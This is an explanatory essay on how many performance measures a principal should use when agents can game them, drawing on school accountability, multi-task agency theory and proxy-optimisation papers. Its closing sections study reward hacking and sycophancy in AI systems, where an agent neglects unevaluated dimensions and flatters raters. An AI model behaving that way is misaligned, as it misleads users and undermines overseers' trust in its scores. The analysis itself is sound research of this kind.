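# How much to measure when measures can be gamed

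## The problem of choosing what to measure

Performance measurement means judging a person, an organisation or a program by quantities that stand in for the result someone wants. It is common because the result is often slow to appear, hard to observe or too complicated to write down. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* gives familiar examples: people care about education but measure test scores, care about health but count steps, and care about good research but count citations.

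In the economics of contracts, the principal is the party who wants a result and chooses the measures, and the agent is the party the principal scores. The true goal is the result the principal wants. A channel is a measurable quantity that serves as a proxy for all or part of that goal, and the measured set is the group of channels that enter the score. The principal has to decide how many channels to include. Adding a channel can provide information about the goal that the others lack, but it can also give the agent another number to game, which means raising it in ways that do nothing for the goal.

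### One test, then five indicators

An education authority might judge a school by a single annual test of reading and arithmetic. *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2020) points out that if reading and arithmetic each count for 50% of such a score, science, art and physical education count for 0%.

Now let the authority widen the score. The Every Student Succeeds Act, a US federal school law, required states to use five types of indicator from the 2017–18 school year, four of them academic and at least one about school quality or student success, as Education Week (2016) reported. The Virginia Department of Education's *Every Student Succeeds Act* page names them: test achievement, academic growth, graduation rate, progress in English-language proficiency, and the school-quality indicator. (Few schools face all five. The Alaska Department of Education's *Required Indicators*, for instance,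 sets a graduation rate only for grades 9 to 12 and makes growth optional there.)

Measuring more than test scores can reveal much more about a teacher's effect on students. Jackson (2016), in *What Do Test Scores Miss?*, used the records of 573,963 ninth-grade students in North Carolina. He combined their course grades, absences, suspensions and on-time promotion to tenth grade into a behaviour index, then estimated how much each teacher affected the index and test scores. The two effects had a correlation of only 0.22, so many teachers who raised scores did little for behaviour. When Jackson predicted graduation from test-score effects alone, a teacher one standard deviation better at raising scores increased a student's chance of finishing high school by 0.15 percentage points. When he included both effects, a one-standard-deviation improvement was associated with an increase of 0.12 points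 for test scores and 1.47 points for behaviour. *The Effects of Teacher Quality*, another analysis of North Carolina records, reports that teachers' effects on test scores had no relation to their students' later arrests, whereas teachers who reduced suspensions and improved attendance also reduced arrests.

But a school can easily alter these measures itself. Teachers award the grades, and the school keeps the register and decides whom to suspend. Jackson calls it "unwise" to use the behaviours directly for accountability, because teachers can manipulate some of them. He built his index after the fact, so no teacher had been aiming at it, and he repeated the analysis with tenth-grade marks to rule out grade inflation by the ninth-grade teachers. Once an authority starts to score absences, however, schools have a reason to manipulate them. A fall in recorded absences may then mean that more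 pupils are attending or that staff are marking the register more leniently, and the authority can't tell which from the number alone.

### Goodhart's law, Campbell's law and four mechanisms

Goodhart's law, which the economist Charles Goodhart formulated in 1975, holds that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". Steele (1999), in *What Is Goodhart's Law?*, stresses that the regularity may have been real but dependent on the institutions of the time. Campbell's law, named after the social scientist Donald Campbell, holds that the more decisions depend on a quantitative social indicator, the more people will corrupt it and the more it will distort the activity it was supposed to monitor.

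*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) separates four mechanisms behind such collapses. It analyses a single metric and remarks only in a footnote that several metrics follow "similar dynamics". That remark is too coarse for deciding how many metrics to use, because adding metrics affects each mechanism quite differently.

Regressional Goodhart is the effect of noise. Suppose a reading equals the goal plus a random error. Selecting the highest readings then favors both good results and lucky errors, so the goal falls short of what the reading suggests. Manheim and Garrabrant call this effect unavoidable for any inexact metric, but extra channels can shrink it. Suppose true school quality and test error are independent and both follow normal distributions with variance 1. A school that scores 2 points above the mean on one test is then, on average, only 1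 point better than the mean. If the 2 points are instead the average of five such tests with independent errors, the error variance falls to 1/5 and the expected advantage rises to about 1.67. The gap narrows from 1 point to a third of a point, but no finite number of tests would close it. Averaging also doesn't remove an error that all five tests share, such as the effect of a flu outbreak during the week of the tests.

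Extremal Goodhart occurs when strong selection pushes a system outside the range where the link between proxy and goal was learned. For example, a wind gauge may read too low in winds above its design tolerance, so its readings no longer track damage in the worst storms. Adding a gauge with a higher tolerance would help, but adding measures can also make the problem worse. A formula that combines five school indicators has more coefficients to estimate from ordinary schools, and strong pressure to raise the total can produce combinations of scores that no ordinary school has shown.

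In causal Goodhart, the principal's own intervention breaks the link between the measure and the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant imagine a teacher who trains general test-taking skill, a shared cause of the results on two correlated tests. Once the teacher changes that skill, the correlation will probably fall. A third test that responds to the same skill adds little protection. A measure that depends on the goal by a separate route adds more, but it also gives the principal another variable to push for its own sake. In Manheim's example, a school that measures attendance may get more pupils into class, where they sleep or disrupt the lesson.

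Adversarial Goodhart requires a second party with its own aims. In the standard illustration, which may be apocryphal, the British authorities in colonial India paid a reward for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect it. Of the Goodhart mechanisms, this is the one that adding metrics can most clearly worsen. Manheim notes that the designer must work out how people can game each new metric and how to stop them. He still expects diverse metrics to make gaming harder overall, because they require different behaviours that partly conflict. That holds only if the metrics have different weaknesses. Testing more subjects, for example, does not help if pupils cheat on every test. V. F. Ridgway was less hopeful in 1956. According to a summary by the emeritus professor James R. Martin, he described harm to organisations from single, multiple and composite measures.

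### Learning about the agent and steering the agent

Whether gaming ruins a channel depends on whether the principal wants to learn something about the agent (prediction) or change what the agent does (incentives). Neal (2013), in *The Consequences of Using One Assessment System To Pursue Two Objectives*, illustrates the difference with the Graduate Record Exam, which American graduate schools use to choose among applicants. Applicants spend time and money on test-taking tricks that probably teach them little of lasting use. If the ablest applicants learn the tricks at least as easily as everyone else, the exam can still rank applicants correctly, and each applicant prepares once.

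The same coaching does far more damage in a system meant to make teachers teach well. Teachers drill test technique year after year and pupils lose lessons, so the system worsens the teaching it was meant to improve. Neal finds that after officials attach consequences to a test, scores on that test typically rise, while scores on low-stakes tests of the same subject rise more slowly or not at all. He grants that this is not conclusive, since two tests never cover identical content.

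Neal attributes this to repeated questions. To compare this year's pupils with last year's, test makers must reuse some questions or try them out beforehand, and a year's paper often repeats 20% or more of the previous one. This makes old papers worth memorising. Neal therefore proposes two separate systems. A low-stakes test with repeated questions would track what pupils know, and a high-stakes test with fresh questions and unpredictable formats would judge teachers. The second test could not place different years on one scale, but it could rank pupils, which he thinks is enough for judging teachers.

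A measure can suit one purpose but not the other even when nobody games it. The share of parents with a degree may predict graduation very well, but a bonus tied to it would not reward anything a teacher does. Behn's *Why Measure Performance?* distinguishes eight managerial purposes, including budgeting and learning, and concludes that no single measure suits them all.

### Observing, scoring and publishing

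A principal can observe a channel, score it, or publish it, and these choices are separable. Observing a channel means recording its reading. Scoring it means giving the reading a weight in the score, which is the amount the score rises when the reading rises by one unit. Publishing means telling agents the channels and weights before they act. For example, an authority could record suspensions for its own information, score only the test, and publish that rule.

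Observation without scoring keeps the information and removes most of the reason to game, but it is not always stable. According to Psych Safety's *Dysfunctional Consequences of Performance Measurements*, Ridgway argued that people tend to read even purely informational measures as a definition of what matters in their job. Principals also sometimes decide to score what they had only been observing. Manheim cites the British phonics check for six-year-olds, which began as a way to find children at risk of reading difficulties and became a way to grade teachers and schools.

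Manheim describes several ways to withhold part of the rule from agents. The principal can keep the metric secret, choose some of the weights after the agents have acted, or draw the weights at random. A secret metric leaks out, because people work out from the rewards what the principal is counting. Weights chosen afterwards look unfair and allow favouritism, and random weights can weaken motivation. Publishing the rule also has a difficulty, because a published rule steers agents only if they expect the principal to keep to it after seeing the readings. The ability to fix a rule in advance and keep to it is called commitment.

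### A model with several activities

Economists study these choices with the linear multi-task agency model, in which one agent divides effort among several activities and the principal rewards the agent based on a weighted sum of measurements. Budde traces the model's use in studying performance measures to a 1994 paper by Feltham and Xie, and says it is popular because it yields exact formulas, which the standard model rarely does.

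The agent chooses an action vector a, a list of numbers with one entry for each activity. For a school the entries might be the effort that goes into teaching the syllabus and the effort that goes into building persistence. The effort costs the agent

½|a|²

that is, half the sum of the squared entries, so each additional unit of an activity costs more than the one before. The true goal is worth

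g·a

to the principal. The vector g lists how much one unit of each activity contributes to the goal, and the dot means that one multiplies matching entries and adds the products. Channel j gives the reading

m_j·a + ε_j

where m_j lists how strongly each activity moves that channel, and ε_j is random noise with mean zero. The score is the weighted sum of the readings,

S = Σ_j w_j (m_j·a + ε_j)

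with w_j as the weight on channel j and the sum running over the measured set. The agent gains from a higher score, so the weights and the vectors m_j together determine where its effort goes. Gaming will enter as a further term that raises a reading, costs the agent something and contributes nothing to g·a.

Surplus is the goal's value minus all the agent's costs, which include effort and, where they arise, gaming and the burden of an uncertain reward. Payment from principal to agent does not count, because one side gains what the other loses. Suppose g = (1, 1), so that syllabus and persistence matter equally. A school that puts one unit of effort into each produces a goal value of 2 at a cost of 1, for a surplus of 1, the highest possible. A school that puts one unit into the syllabus and none into persistence produces a value of 1 at a cost of ½, for a surplus of ½. A test with m_1 =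 (1, 0) gives the same expected reading for both schools. A second channel with m_2 = (0, 1) would give different expected readings.

Neth calls that test a subset proxy, one that responds to only some features of the goal. He contrasts it with a correlated proxy, which tracks something the principal does not value in itself but expects to move together with the goal. Baker (2002), in *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts*, characterises a performance measure by its distortion and its risk. In the notation above, distortion concerns how far the direction of m_j departs from that of g, and risk concerns the size of the noise.

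By design, the model leaves out competition for time between activities. With the cost ½|a|², an extra hour on the syllabus does not raise the cost of an hour on persistence, but a real school has a fixed timetable and must take that hour from another activity.

### Informative, safe and admissible sets

A set of measures is informative if it still helps to predict the goal, or to direct effort toward it, after agents have responded to being scored. For example, absences may predict graduation well when schools aren't scored on them, but poorly once schools are scored and learn to record fewer.

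A set of measures is safe if optimising its score does not harm the goal relative to a stated benchmark. The benchmark has to be explicit because whether the set is safe can depend on it. For example, using five indicators might leave pupils better off than using no score, but worse off than using the test alone.

A set of measures is admissible if it is both informative and safe. Neither property guarantees the other. Measuring nothing is trivially safe against a benchmark of no scoring, but it conveys no information. A heavily coached exam can be informative without being safe, since it might still rank schools correctly while every school wastes a month on drill.

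The question is whether an admissible set exists for a given goal, stock of channels and range of opportunities to game them. The answer depends partly on the vectors g and m_j, which determine which parts of the goal the channels can reach. It also depends on how easily the agent can move a reading by gaming, whether the principal can commit to a rule, and how far the agent can search for actions with a higher score.

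## What another measure adds

### The informativeness principle

Economists first worked out which measures to include for a simple case, in which the agent chooses only how hard to work. The principal sees an outcome x, such as a test result, that depends on both effort and luck. The agent is risk-averse (it dislikes uncertain pay), so the principal has to compensate it for any luck that affects its reward. The principal could also base the reward on a second signal y. Holmstrom (1979), in *Moral hazard and observability*, proved that y is worth adding if and only if it carries information about the agent's effort that x does not. This result is called the informativeness principle.

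In symbols, y is worthless when the joint probability of the two readings splits into two factors,

f(x, y | a) = p(x | a) · q(y | x)

where a is effort. The factor p gives the probability of each outcome at a given level of effort, and q gives the probability of each value of y once x is known. Effort does not appear in q, so someone who already knows x learns nothing more about effort from y. Statisticians call x a sufficient statistic in this case.

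Holmström's Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (2016), illustrates the principle with burglary insurance. A householder can take precautions that make a break-in less likely but have no effect on how much a burglar takes. A break-in is therefore evidence about the precautions, but the size of the loss adds no further evidence. The best policy makes the householder pay a fixed amount after any break-in and covers the rest of the loss.

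A signal can be informative even if the agent has no influence on it. If y reflects some of the luck that affected x, the principal can use y to filter that luck out. For example, results from neighbouring schools help an authority judge whether a flu outbreak pulled down a school's scores. Holmstrom's example is a repairman who looks after some parts of a machine but not others. If the owner can find out which part failed, the owner can pay him more when the failure was outside his control, and getting the same care from him then costs less.

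Holmstrom showed that even a very noisy signal is worth using if it is free, although it makes pay more random. If the principal gives y a tiny weight w, the gain from better incentives grows in proportion to w, while the loss from the extra risk grows in proportion to w², so the gain is larger when w is small enough. But he also pointed out that the result doesn't show how much a signal is worth, and the amount may be negligible. An authority that has to pay for a pupil survey can't decide from the principle alone whether to run it.

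### Why a free measure cannot hurt

An extra signal, y, never has negative value, because the principal can give it a weight of zero. Any rule the principal could write without y is therefore still available with it, so the best rule with y can't be worse than the best rule without it. Duke University's *Information in moral hazard* (2025), a set of lecture slides, accordingly describes the value of a second measure as always zero or positive.

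The argument assumes that the signal costs nothing to collect and that the principal can hold its weight at zero. It also assumes that adding the signal doesn't change the agent's options, which fails if the agent can tamper with the reading.

An extra measure has strictly positive value only under further conditions. Harris and Raviv (1979) found no gain from monitoring an agent who is risk-neutral, meaning one who cares only about average pay. The principal can let such an agent keep the whole outcome in return for a fixed fee, which gives the agent every reason to work well. This works only if the parties can write the outcome into a contract. They can't do that when the true goal is something like a good education, so extra measures can be valuable even if the agent is risk-neutral.

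Holmstrom's proof also lets the principal use any formula for the reward, however complicated. He remarked that if the principal considers only some formulas, such as linear ones, an informative signal may not help. The proof also has a technical gap, because Holmstrom checks only that the agent would not gain from small changes in effort and assumes the same is true of large ones. *The informativeness principle without the first-order approach* (2018) replaces his condition with one that accounts for large changes.

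### Where a score sends effort

With several activities, the principal also has to care about how the agent divides its effort. In the linear model, suppose the agent receives its score as pay, plus a fixed sum. The noise averages out to zero, so the agent's expected gain from the action vector a, apart from the fixed sum and any dislike of risk, is

Σ_j w_j (m_j·a) − ½|a|²

One more unit of activity i raises the expected score by Σ_j w_j m_ji, where m_ji is the i-th entry of m_j. At the margin it costs the agent a_i. The agent keeps adding effort until the two are equal, and doing this for every activity gives

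a = Σ_j w_j m_j

The principal therefore can't ask for any effort it likes. It can only induce weighted combinations of the vectors of the channels it scores.

Leaving risk aside for the moment, one can rewrite the surplus as

g·a − ½|a|² = ½|g|² − ½|g − a|²

The best possible effort is a = g, and any other effort loses half its squared distance from g. Effort is undistorted if it points in the same direction as g, even if there is too little of it. The principal can therefore induce undistorted effort only if some weighted combination of the measured channels points in the same direction as g (the span condition).

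In the school example, g = (1, 1) for syllabus and persistence, and the test has m_1 = (1, 0). The induced effort is (w_1, 0), so no weight on the test will produce any work on persistence. The surplus is w_1 − ½w_1², which is highest at w_1 = 1, where it equals ½. Adding a second measure with m_2 = (0, 1) and setting both weights to 1 raises effort to (1, 1) and doubles the surplus to 1.

The second channel doesn't have to measure persistence alone. A pupil survey with m_2 = (1, 2) responds to both activities, and a weight of ½ on each channel again gives (1, 1). But a second test with m_2 = (2, 0) leaves the surplus at ½, because it responds more strongly than the first test but points in the same direction.

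If the survey instead has m_2 = (2, 1), the only weights that produce (1, 1) are 1 on the survey and −1 on the test, so the authority would have to penalise schools for good test results. A school could escape the penalty by having its pupils leave answers blank. If the authority rules out negative weights, it does best to drop the test and give the survey a weight of 0.6, which yields a surplus of 0.9.

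Budde (2007), in *Performance Measure Congruity and the Balanced Scorecard*, turns this into an index of congruence for a set of measures. The index is the share of the best possible surplus that the set can achieve when the agent is risk-neutral, and it equals the squared cosine of the angle between g and the best effort the set can induce. The test alone is at 45 degrees to g and has an index of ½. The survey with m_2 = (2, 1) has an index of 0.9.

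Budde used the index to study the balanced scorecard, a management tool that combines financial and non-financial measures. He calls a set balanced if no change in effort can move just one measure while leaving the other measures and the goal unchanged. If the set is balanced and none of its measures is redundant, it can deliver the full surplus and every measure gets a non-zero weight. Leaving any one of them out then lowers the surplus. (Budde states that balance is enough for the full surplus even with redundant measures. But two copies of the same test meet his definition, since whatever moves one moves the other, and in the school example they deliver only half.)

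### How noise shrinks the weights

A risk-averse agent bears a further cost. If the errors in the channels are independent of each other, that cost is

½ r Σ_j w_j² σ_j²

where r measures how strongly the agent dislikes risk and σ_j² is the variance of ε_j. The principal now chooses the weights to maximise the surplus after subtracting this cost. With m_1 = (1, 0) and m_2 = (0, 1), it can set each weight separately, and the best one is

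w_j = 1 / (1 + rσ_j²)

Holmström's lecture derives the same formula for a single task, with an extra factor for how steeply the agent's costs rise. More noise or more dislike of risk makes the weight smaller, but never zero. In this example, each channel adds half its weight to the surplus.

Suppose r = 1, the test is fairly precise (variance ¼), and the persistence channel is noisy (variance 4). The test then gets a weight of 0.8 and the persistence channel 0.2.

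| Scored channels | Weights | Effort | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test only, no risk cost | 1 | (1, 0) | 0.50 |
| Both, no risk cost | 1 and 1 | (1, 1) | 1.00 |
| Test only, with risk cost | 0.8 | (0.8, 0) | 0.40 |
| Both, best weights | 0.8 and 0.2 | (0.8, 0.2) | 0.50 |
| Both, best equal weights | 0.32 and 0.32 | (0.32, 0.32) | 0.32 |

The second channel adds 0.50 to the surplus without a risk cost, but only 0.10 with one. If the authority insists on undistorted effort, which here requires equal weights, the surplus is at most 0.32 (last row), less than it would get from scoring the test alone. The loss comes from giving the noisy channel as much weight as the precise one, not from having it available.

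Feltham and Xie's 1994 paper centred its analysis on this conflict between direction and noise. *Task-Specific Abilities in Multi-Task Agency Relations* (Thiele, 2007) describes how they distinguished measures by their precision and their congruence, the opposite of Baker's distortion. A channel is perfectly congruent if m_j is a multiple of g.

In Feltham and Xie's model, an extra measure has no value exactly when its best weight is zero. To see when that happens, suppose the principal already scores channel 1 at its best weight w_1 and considers putting a small weight on channel 2. Each unit of new weight shifts effort by m_2, which adds m_2·(g − w_1 m_1) to the surplus. It also changes the risk cost by r w_1 σ_12, where σ_12 is the covariance of the two errors, a measure of how far they move together. Channel 2 is therefore worthless when

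m_2·(g − w_1 m_1) = r w_1 σ_12

The vector g − w_1 m_1 is the difference between the effort that would best serve the goal and the effort that the present score induces. If the errors are independent, the right-hand side is zero, and channel 2 has value unless it is perpendicular to this difference.

Even an informative channel can add nothing. Suppose channel 1 has m_1 = (1, 1) and channel 2 measures the difference between the two activities, so that m_2 = (1, −1). Channel 2 reveals something about how the school divided its effort, but channel 1 already leads the school to divide it evenly, so there is nothing to correct. This illustrates Holmstrom's remark that an informative signal may add nothing under a restricted class of formulas.

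The same condition shows why repeating a measurement can be worthwhile. A second test of the same material, with the same variance and an independent error, was useless when risk had no cost. Averaging the two tests halves the variance, which raises the surplus from 0.40 to 0.44 when risk has a cost. Adding the persistence channel instead raises the surplus to 0.50, so it is the better addition here, but the second test would be better if the channel's variance were above 10.25 instead of 4. A flu record also has value if it is correlated with the error in the test, even though no school can influence it.

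### Enough measures to remove distortion

Thiele showed that having as many linearly independent channels as activities is enough to align effort exactly with g. Channels are linearly independent when no channel's vector is a weighted combination of the others. Fewer will do in some cases, such as when one channel is already perfectly congruent. Simply counting channels can mislead. If a school has a third activity, such as pastoral care, none of the three channels with vectors (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 0) responds to it, so no set of weights on them will encourage it.

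Thiele also found that removing all distortion is rarely the best use of the measures. It is optimal only when the weights that straighten out effort are also the weights that make the score as precise as possible. In the school example with independent errors, this means that the two channels must be equally noisy. If both have a variance of 1, each gets a weight of ½ and effort is (½, ½), which has the right direction but half the ideal strength. Reaching the ideal strength as well requires an agent who is risk-neutral or channels without any noise. (For a given goal, Thiele's condition on the noise is slightly stricter than it has to be. Two equally noisy channels whose errors are correlated fail his condition, yet in the school example they also get equal weights and induce undistorted effort.)

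An authority whose measures already span the goal should usually accept some distortion. How much depends on the noise in the measures that cover the neglected activities. Another measure can still help by making those readings more precise.

### When an accurate measure deserves little weight or none

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) adds competition between activities for the agent's time and attention, which the examples so far leave out. Its leading example is the American dispute over paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder and take more interest in how their pupils did. Opponents expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking, and spoken and written expression so they could drill the basic skills in the test. Some opponents preferred a fixed wage to any reward based on such a narrow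 measure.

Holmstrom and Milgrom modelled this with two activities, teaching basic skills, which a test measures, and teaching higher-order thinking, which nothing measures. Let B_1 and B_2 be the value to the principal of one more unit of each. Let C_11 and C_22 be the rates at which the marginal cost of each activity rises as the teacher does more of it, and let C_12 be the rate at which more of one raises the marginal cost of the other. The best weight on the test is then

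w_1 = (B_1 − B_2 C_12/C_22) / (1 + rσ_1²(C_11 − C_12²/C_22))

The numerator is the value of more basic-skills teaching minus the value of the higher-order teaching it displaces. The denominator is the discount for noise. If the activities compete, C_12 is positive and the weight falls. C_12 can also be negative, for instance if pupils who read well are easier to teach to reason, and then the case for rewarding test scores is stronger.

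The formula applies only if teachers do some higher-order teaching without being paid for it. Holmstrom and Milgrom consider this realistic, because people often enjoy their work up to a point. Consider a school with the cost

½(a_1² + a_2²) + ½a_1a_2 − (a_1 + a_2)

where the middle term makes the activities compete and the last term represents the enjoyment. Let g = (1, 1) and let the test be perfectly accurate. With no weight on the test, effort is (0.67, 0.67) and the surplus is 2. A weight of ½ raises syllabus work to 1.33 and cuts persistence work to 0.33, for a surplus of 2.17, which is the best the test can achieve. A weight of 1 produces effort of (2, 0) and brings the surplus back to 2. Paying the full value of test results is therefore no better than not rewarding them at all.

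If the authority also gets an accurate measure of persistence, it can give both measures a weight of 1. Effort then becomes (1.33, 1.33) and the surplus rises to 2.67. The new measure directs effort towards persistence and makes it safe to double the weight on the test. Holmström's lecture draws the practical lesson that hard-to-measure work can be encouraged either by rewarding whatever poor measure of it exists or by reducing the rewards for work that competes with it.

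In the extreme case, the agent cares only about its total effort, not how that effort is divided. Any positive weight on one activity then draws all effort away from the unrewarded one. Holmstrom and Milgrom apply this to home remodelling, where contracts seldom reward finishing on time even though delays are common and easy to observe. They suppose that the job is worthless without unmeasured qualities such as courtesy and attention to detail. Under fixed pay, the contractor does a comfortable amount of work and is willing to divide it as the homeowner asks, but a bonus for speed draws all of the contractor's attention to speed. The best contract therefore has no bonus, even for a contractor who doesn't mind risk.

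The measure of timeliness does not have negative value, because the homeowner can ignore it, but its accuracy is not a reason to use it. The conclusion that pay should be fixed depends on two strong assumptions, that the activities are perfect substitutes for the agent and that the unmeasured one is indispensable. Neither holds in the school example, where the test should still get half weight. Critics of test-based pay are right about the direction of the effect, but whether the best weight is zero depends on how strongly the activities compete and how much unrewarded work teachers would do anyway.

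Some evidence suggests that activities do compete in this way. Thiele (2007), in *Performance Measurement in Multi-Task Agencies*, cites Brickley and Zimmerman's study of the University of Rochester's business school, which changed how it evaluated and rewarded faculty in the early 1990s. Teaching then improved significantly, and research output declined. The study covers only one school, and other things may have changed at the same time. Holmstrom and Milgrom cite research on American electronics firms, which found that the difficulty of measuring individual sales best predicted whether a firm employed its own sales staff rather than independent representatives. This fits their prediction that firms rely on employees with weaker incentives where measurement is poor, but it doesn't show that the weaker incentives led to better results.

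## What an unmeasured part of the goal costs

An authority that worries about gaming might measure very little. This is fairly harmless if activities don't compete, since a test that ignores persistence doesn't reduce it. But when the measured and unmeasured parts of the goal draw on the same resource, as in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, the agent can raise its score by taking from the unmeasured parts.

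### Attributes that share a resource

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, model a principal who values L attributes of the world and wants more of each. A state s lists the amount of every attribute, and U(s) is its value to the principal. A state is feasible only if

C(s) ≤ 0

where C also rises with every attribute, so having more of one leaves less room for the others. Each attribute i has a floor b_i below which it cannot fall. The principal gives the agent a proxy that depends on only J of the attributes, with J smaller than L. The agent then changes the world step by step until the proxy is as high as it can go.

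The paper's example is a platform that ranks posts for its users. The designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Total value is the sum of these four, and their squares can add up to at most 100, a limit that represents users' limited attention. Well-being is extremely hard to measure, so the designers score only revenue and engagement.

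Suppose the four attributes start at (1, 1, 7, 7), for a value of 16, and none can fall below zero. As the agent raises revenue and engagement together, the value rises to its maximum of 20, when every attribute equals 5. The proxy is still rising at that point, so the agent continues to (7.07, 7.07, 0, 0), where the value is 14.1, less than at the start. This happens even though both measures stay accurate and the agent games neither.

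Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the process settles on a final state, every unmeasured attribute is at its lowest possible value in that state. If one were higher, the agent could lower it and use the freed resource to raise a measured attribute.

### When the loss has no limit

How bad this is depends on the floor and on what the principal loses along the way. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give two conditions under which optimising any incomplete proxy eventually pushes the value below any level one cares to name:

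- For every level u, the set of feasible states worth at least u is compact, which means that it contains its own boundary and does not stretch to infinity in any direction. Loosely, a large enough change in any direction makes the world either infeasible or bad.
- At least one omitted attribute has a low enough floor.

The first condition is also necessary for such a guarantee. If it fails, the agent can push at least one incomplete proxy to its limit while the value keeps returning to a fixed level.

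A school with two attributes shows both conditions at work. Let s_1 and s_2 be the attention that goes to the syllabus and to persistence, measured from an even split, with s_1 + s_2 ≤ 0. Let the value be

2 − e^(−s_1) − e^(−s_2)

so that each attribute matters more the scarcer it is. If the authority scores only the syllabus and the school moves t units of attention to it, the value becomes 2 − e^(−t) − e^t. That is 0 at the even split, −1.1 after one unit and −18.1 after three, and it keeps falling. If persistence cannot drop below −1, the fall stops at −1.1. And if the value were simply s_1 + s_2, moving attention would cost nothing, because the authority would be equally happy with any split. The first condition fails in that case.

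Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also give an easier test for the first condition, which the school passes. They define an attribute's sensitivity as the value added by a small increase in it, divided by the resource the increase uses. The first condition holds if each attribute's sensitivity never rises and tends to zero as the attribute grows, if value and resource use are both sums of separate terms for each attribute, and if each additional unit of an attribute uses at least some fixed positive amount of the resource.

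The platform does not, although Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell present it as a case of their theorem. A sum of squares rises again once an attribute drops below zero, so making well-being negative frees no attention. The example still shows that an accurate but incomplete score can leave the principal worse off than no score, but the loss is bounded. A real principal would benefit from finding out how far each omitted attribute could fall. A school can't cut teaching hours below zero, for example, but it can do a great deal of damage to a child's health.

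Two other papers draw broader conclusions from the same mechanism. In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue that the gap between proxy and goal can grow along any dimension the proxy leaves unconstrained, and they call severe failure a plausible default for general-purpose AI. They infer this from how hard such failure is to rule out and do not estimate how often it happens. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) measure the missing part of the goal in bits of information rather than by counting attributes, and they see limiting the agent's capability as the solution.

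### Holding the rest still, or changing the measures

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that two changes to the set-up can protect the principal. One is to make the agent keep every omitted attribute at its starting level. If the proxy scores the measured attributes the way the principal values them, any gain in the proxy is then a real gain. But this can rule out improvement. On the platform, holding diversity and well-being at 7 leaves no spare attention for revenue and engagement, so the value stays at 16. It is also hard to tell an agent which attributes to leave alone when there are many and nobody has listed them.

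The other change is to let the principal replace the proxy at regular intervals or switch the agent off. This does not help if the agent wastes resources, because it could destroy a great deal of diversity for a tiny gain in revenue. The principal's safest choice is then to switch it off immediately. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume an efficient agent, which changes attributes no more than its gain in the proxy requires. The principal should then score the J most sensitive attributes, and the value is certain to rise if the changes are small enough.

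At (1, 1, 7, 7), revenue and engagement have a sensitivity of 0.5 and the other two about 0.07, so the designers were right to start with that pair but wrong to keep it. At (5, 5, 5, 5), all four sensitivities are equal, and the principal should stop. The guarantee of improvement can also end much earlier. At (1, 1, 1, 9.85), where the value is only 12.85, three attributes tie for most sensitive, and a principal who can score only two has no guaranteed improvement.

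Combining the two remedies solves this. The principal scores the most sensitive attribute and the least sensitive one while holding the others fixed, then picks a new pair. On the platform, scoring revenue and diversity first leads to (5, 1, 5, 7), worth 18, and then scoring engagement and well-being leads to the optimum of 20. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this procedure converges to the best state if U is concave and C is convex (roughly, diminishing returns and rising costs). Flo, who summarised the paper for the Alignment Newsletter, found it interesting that the frequency of updates matters even when the agent's changes are reversible.

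Rotating the measures works only if the principal can score any attribute, including well-being, even if it can score only a few at a time. The principal must also know the current sensitivities. Rotation therefore helps when the principal can't measure everything at once, but it doesn't help with a part of the goal that nobody knows how to measure.

### Dividing a fixed budget of effort

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, derive a milder but more detailed result. (An AI system reward hacks when it exploits gaps in its evaluation to score well without serving the designer's goal.) In their model, the quality of the agent's work has N dimensions, and the principal evaluates K of them, where K < N. The agent divides a fixed amount of effort among the dimensions. Effort e_i on dimension i produces quality f_i(e_i), with diminishing returns.

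Let v_i be the value of dimension i to the principal and w_i its weight in the score. (Wang and Huang write these as w_i and r_i.) The agent behaves as if its own weight on dimension i were

u_i = λw_i + (1 − λ)v_i if the principal evaluates it

u_i = (1 − λ)v_i if not

λ is the degree, from 0 to 1, to which the agent is driven by the score rather than by a concern for the goal that it has already absorbed. In principle, one can estimate λ by comparing the agent's behaviour with and without evaluation.

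Wang and Huang prove that unevaluated dimensions get less effort than they should. In the best division, the value of one more unit of effort, v_i f_i′(e_i), is the same in every dimension. The agent instead equalises u_i f_i′(e_i). The ratio u_i/v_i is 1 − λ for every unevaluated dimension and higher for every evaluated one. Now suppose that an unevaluated dimension got at least as much effort as in the best division. The agent would then give the other unevaluated dimensions at least their best amount too, and the evaluated ones more than theirs, since it favours them. The total would exceed the budget, which is impossible. (This assumes that every dimension gets some effort. If not, the agent may abandon an unevaluated dimension entirely.)

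They call the ratio D_i = u_i/v_i the distortion index and use it to explain sycophancy, the tendency of AI systems to flatter users. If human raters struggle to tell an unwelcome truth from a pleasing mistake, the score overweights satisfaction relative to accuracy, and the agent tries too hard to please.

Suppose an assistant's answers should be accurate, satisfying and easy to check, and these three dimensions are equally valuable (v_i = 1). Suppose also that λ is ½ and that quality on each dimension is the square root of the effort spent on it. The assistant's effort on each dimension is then proportional to u_i², while the ideal is to spend a third of its effort on each.

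| Weights in the score | D for accuracy, satisfaction, checkability | Shares of effort | Share of best value achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2, 3, none | 1.1, 2.0, 0.5 | 22%, 73%, 5% | 89% |
| 0.8, 0.8, none | 0.9, 0.9, 0.5 | 43%, 43%, 13% | 97% |
| 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 33%, 33%, 33% | 100% |
| None, none, none | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 33%, 33%, 33% | 100% |

Checkability gets too little effort in the first two rows, as the proof predicts. But Wang and Huang also claim that an evaluated dimension gets too much effort exactly when its index is above 1, and the table contradicts this. Accuracy gets too little effort in the first row, where its index is 1.1, and too much in the second, where its index is 0.9. Because the budget is fixed, whether a dimension gets too much effort depends on how its index compares with the others. In this example, it gets too much if its index is above the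 root mean square of all three.

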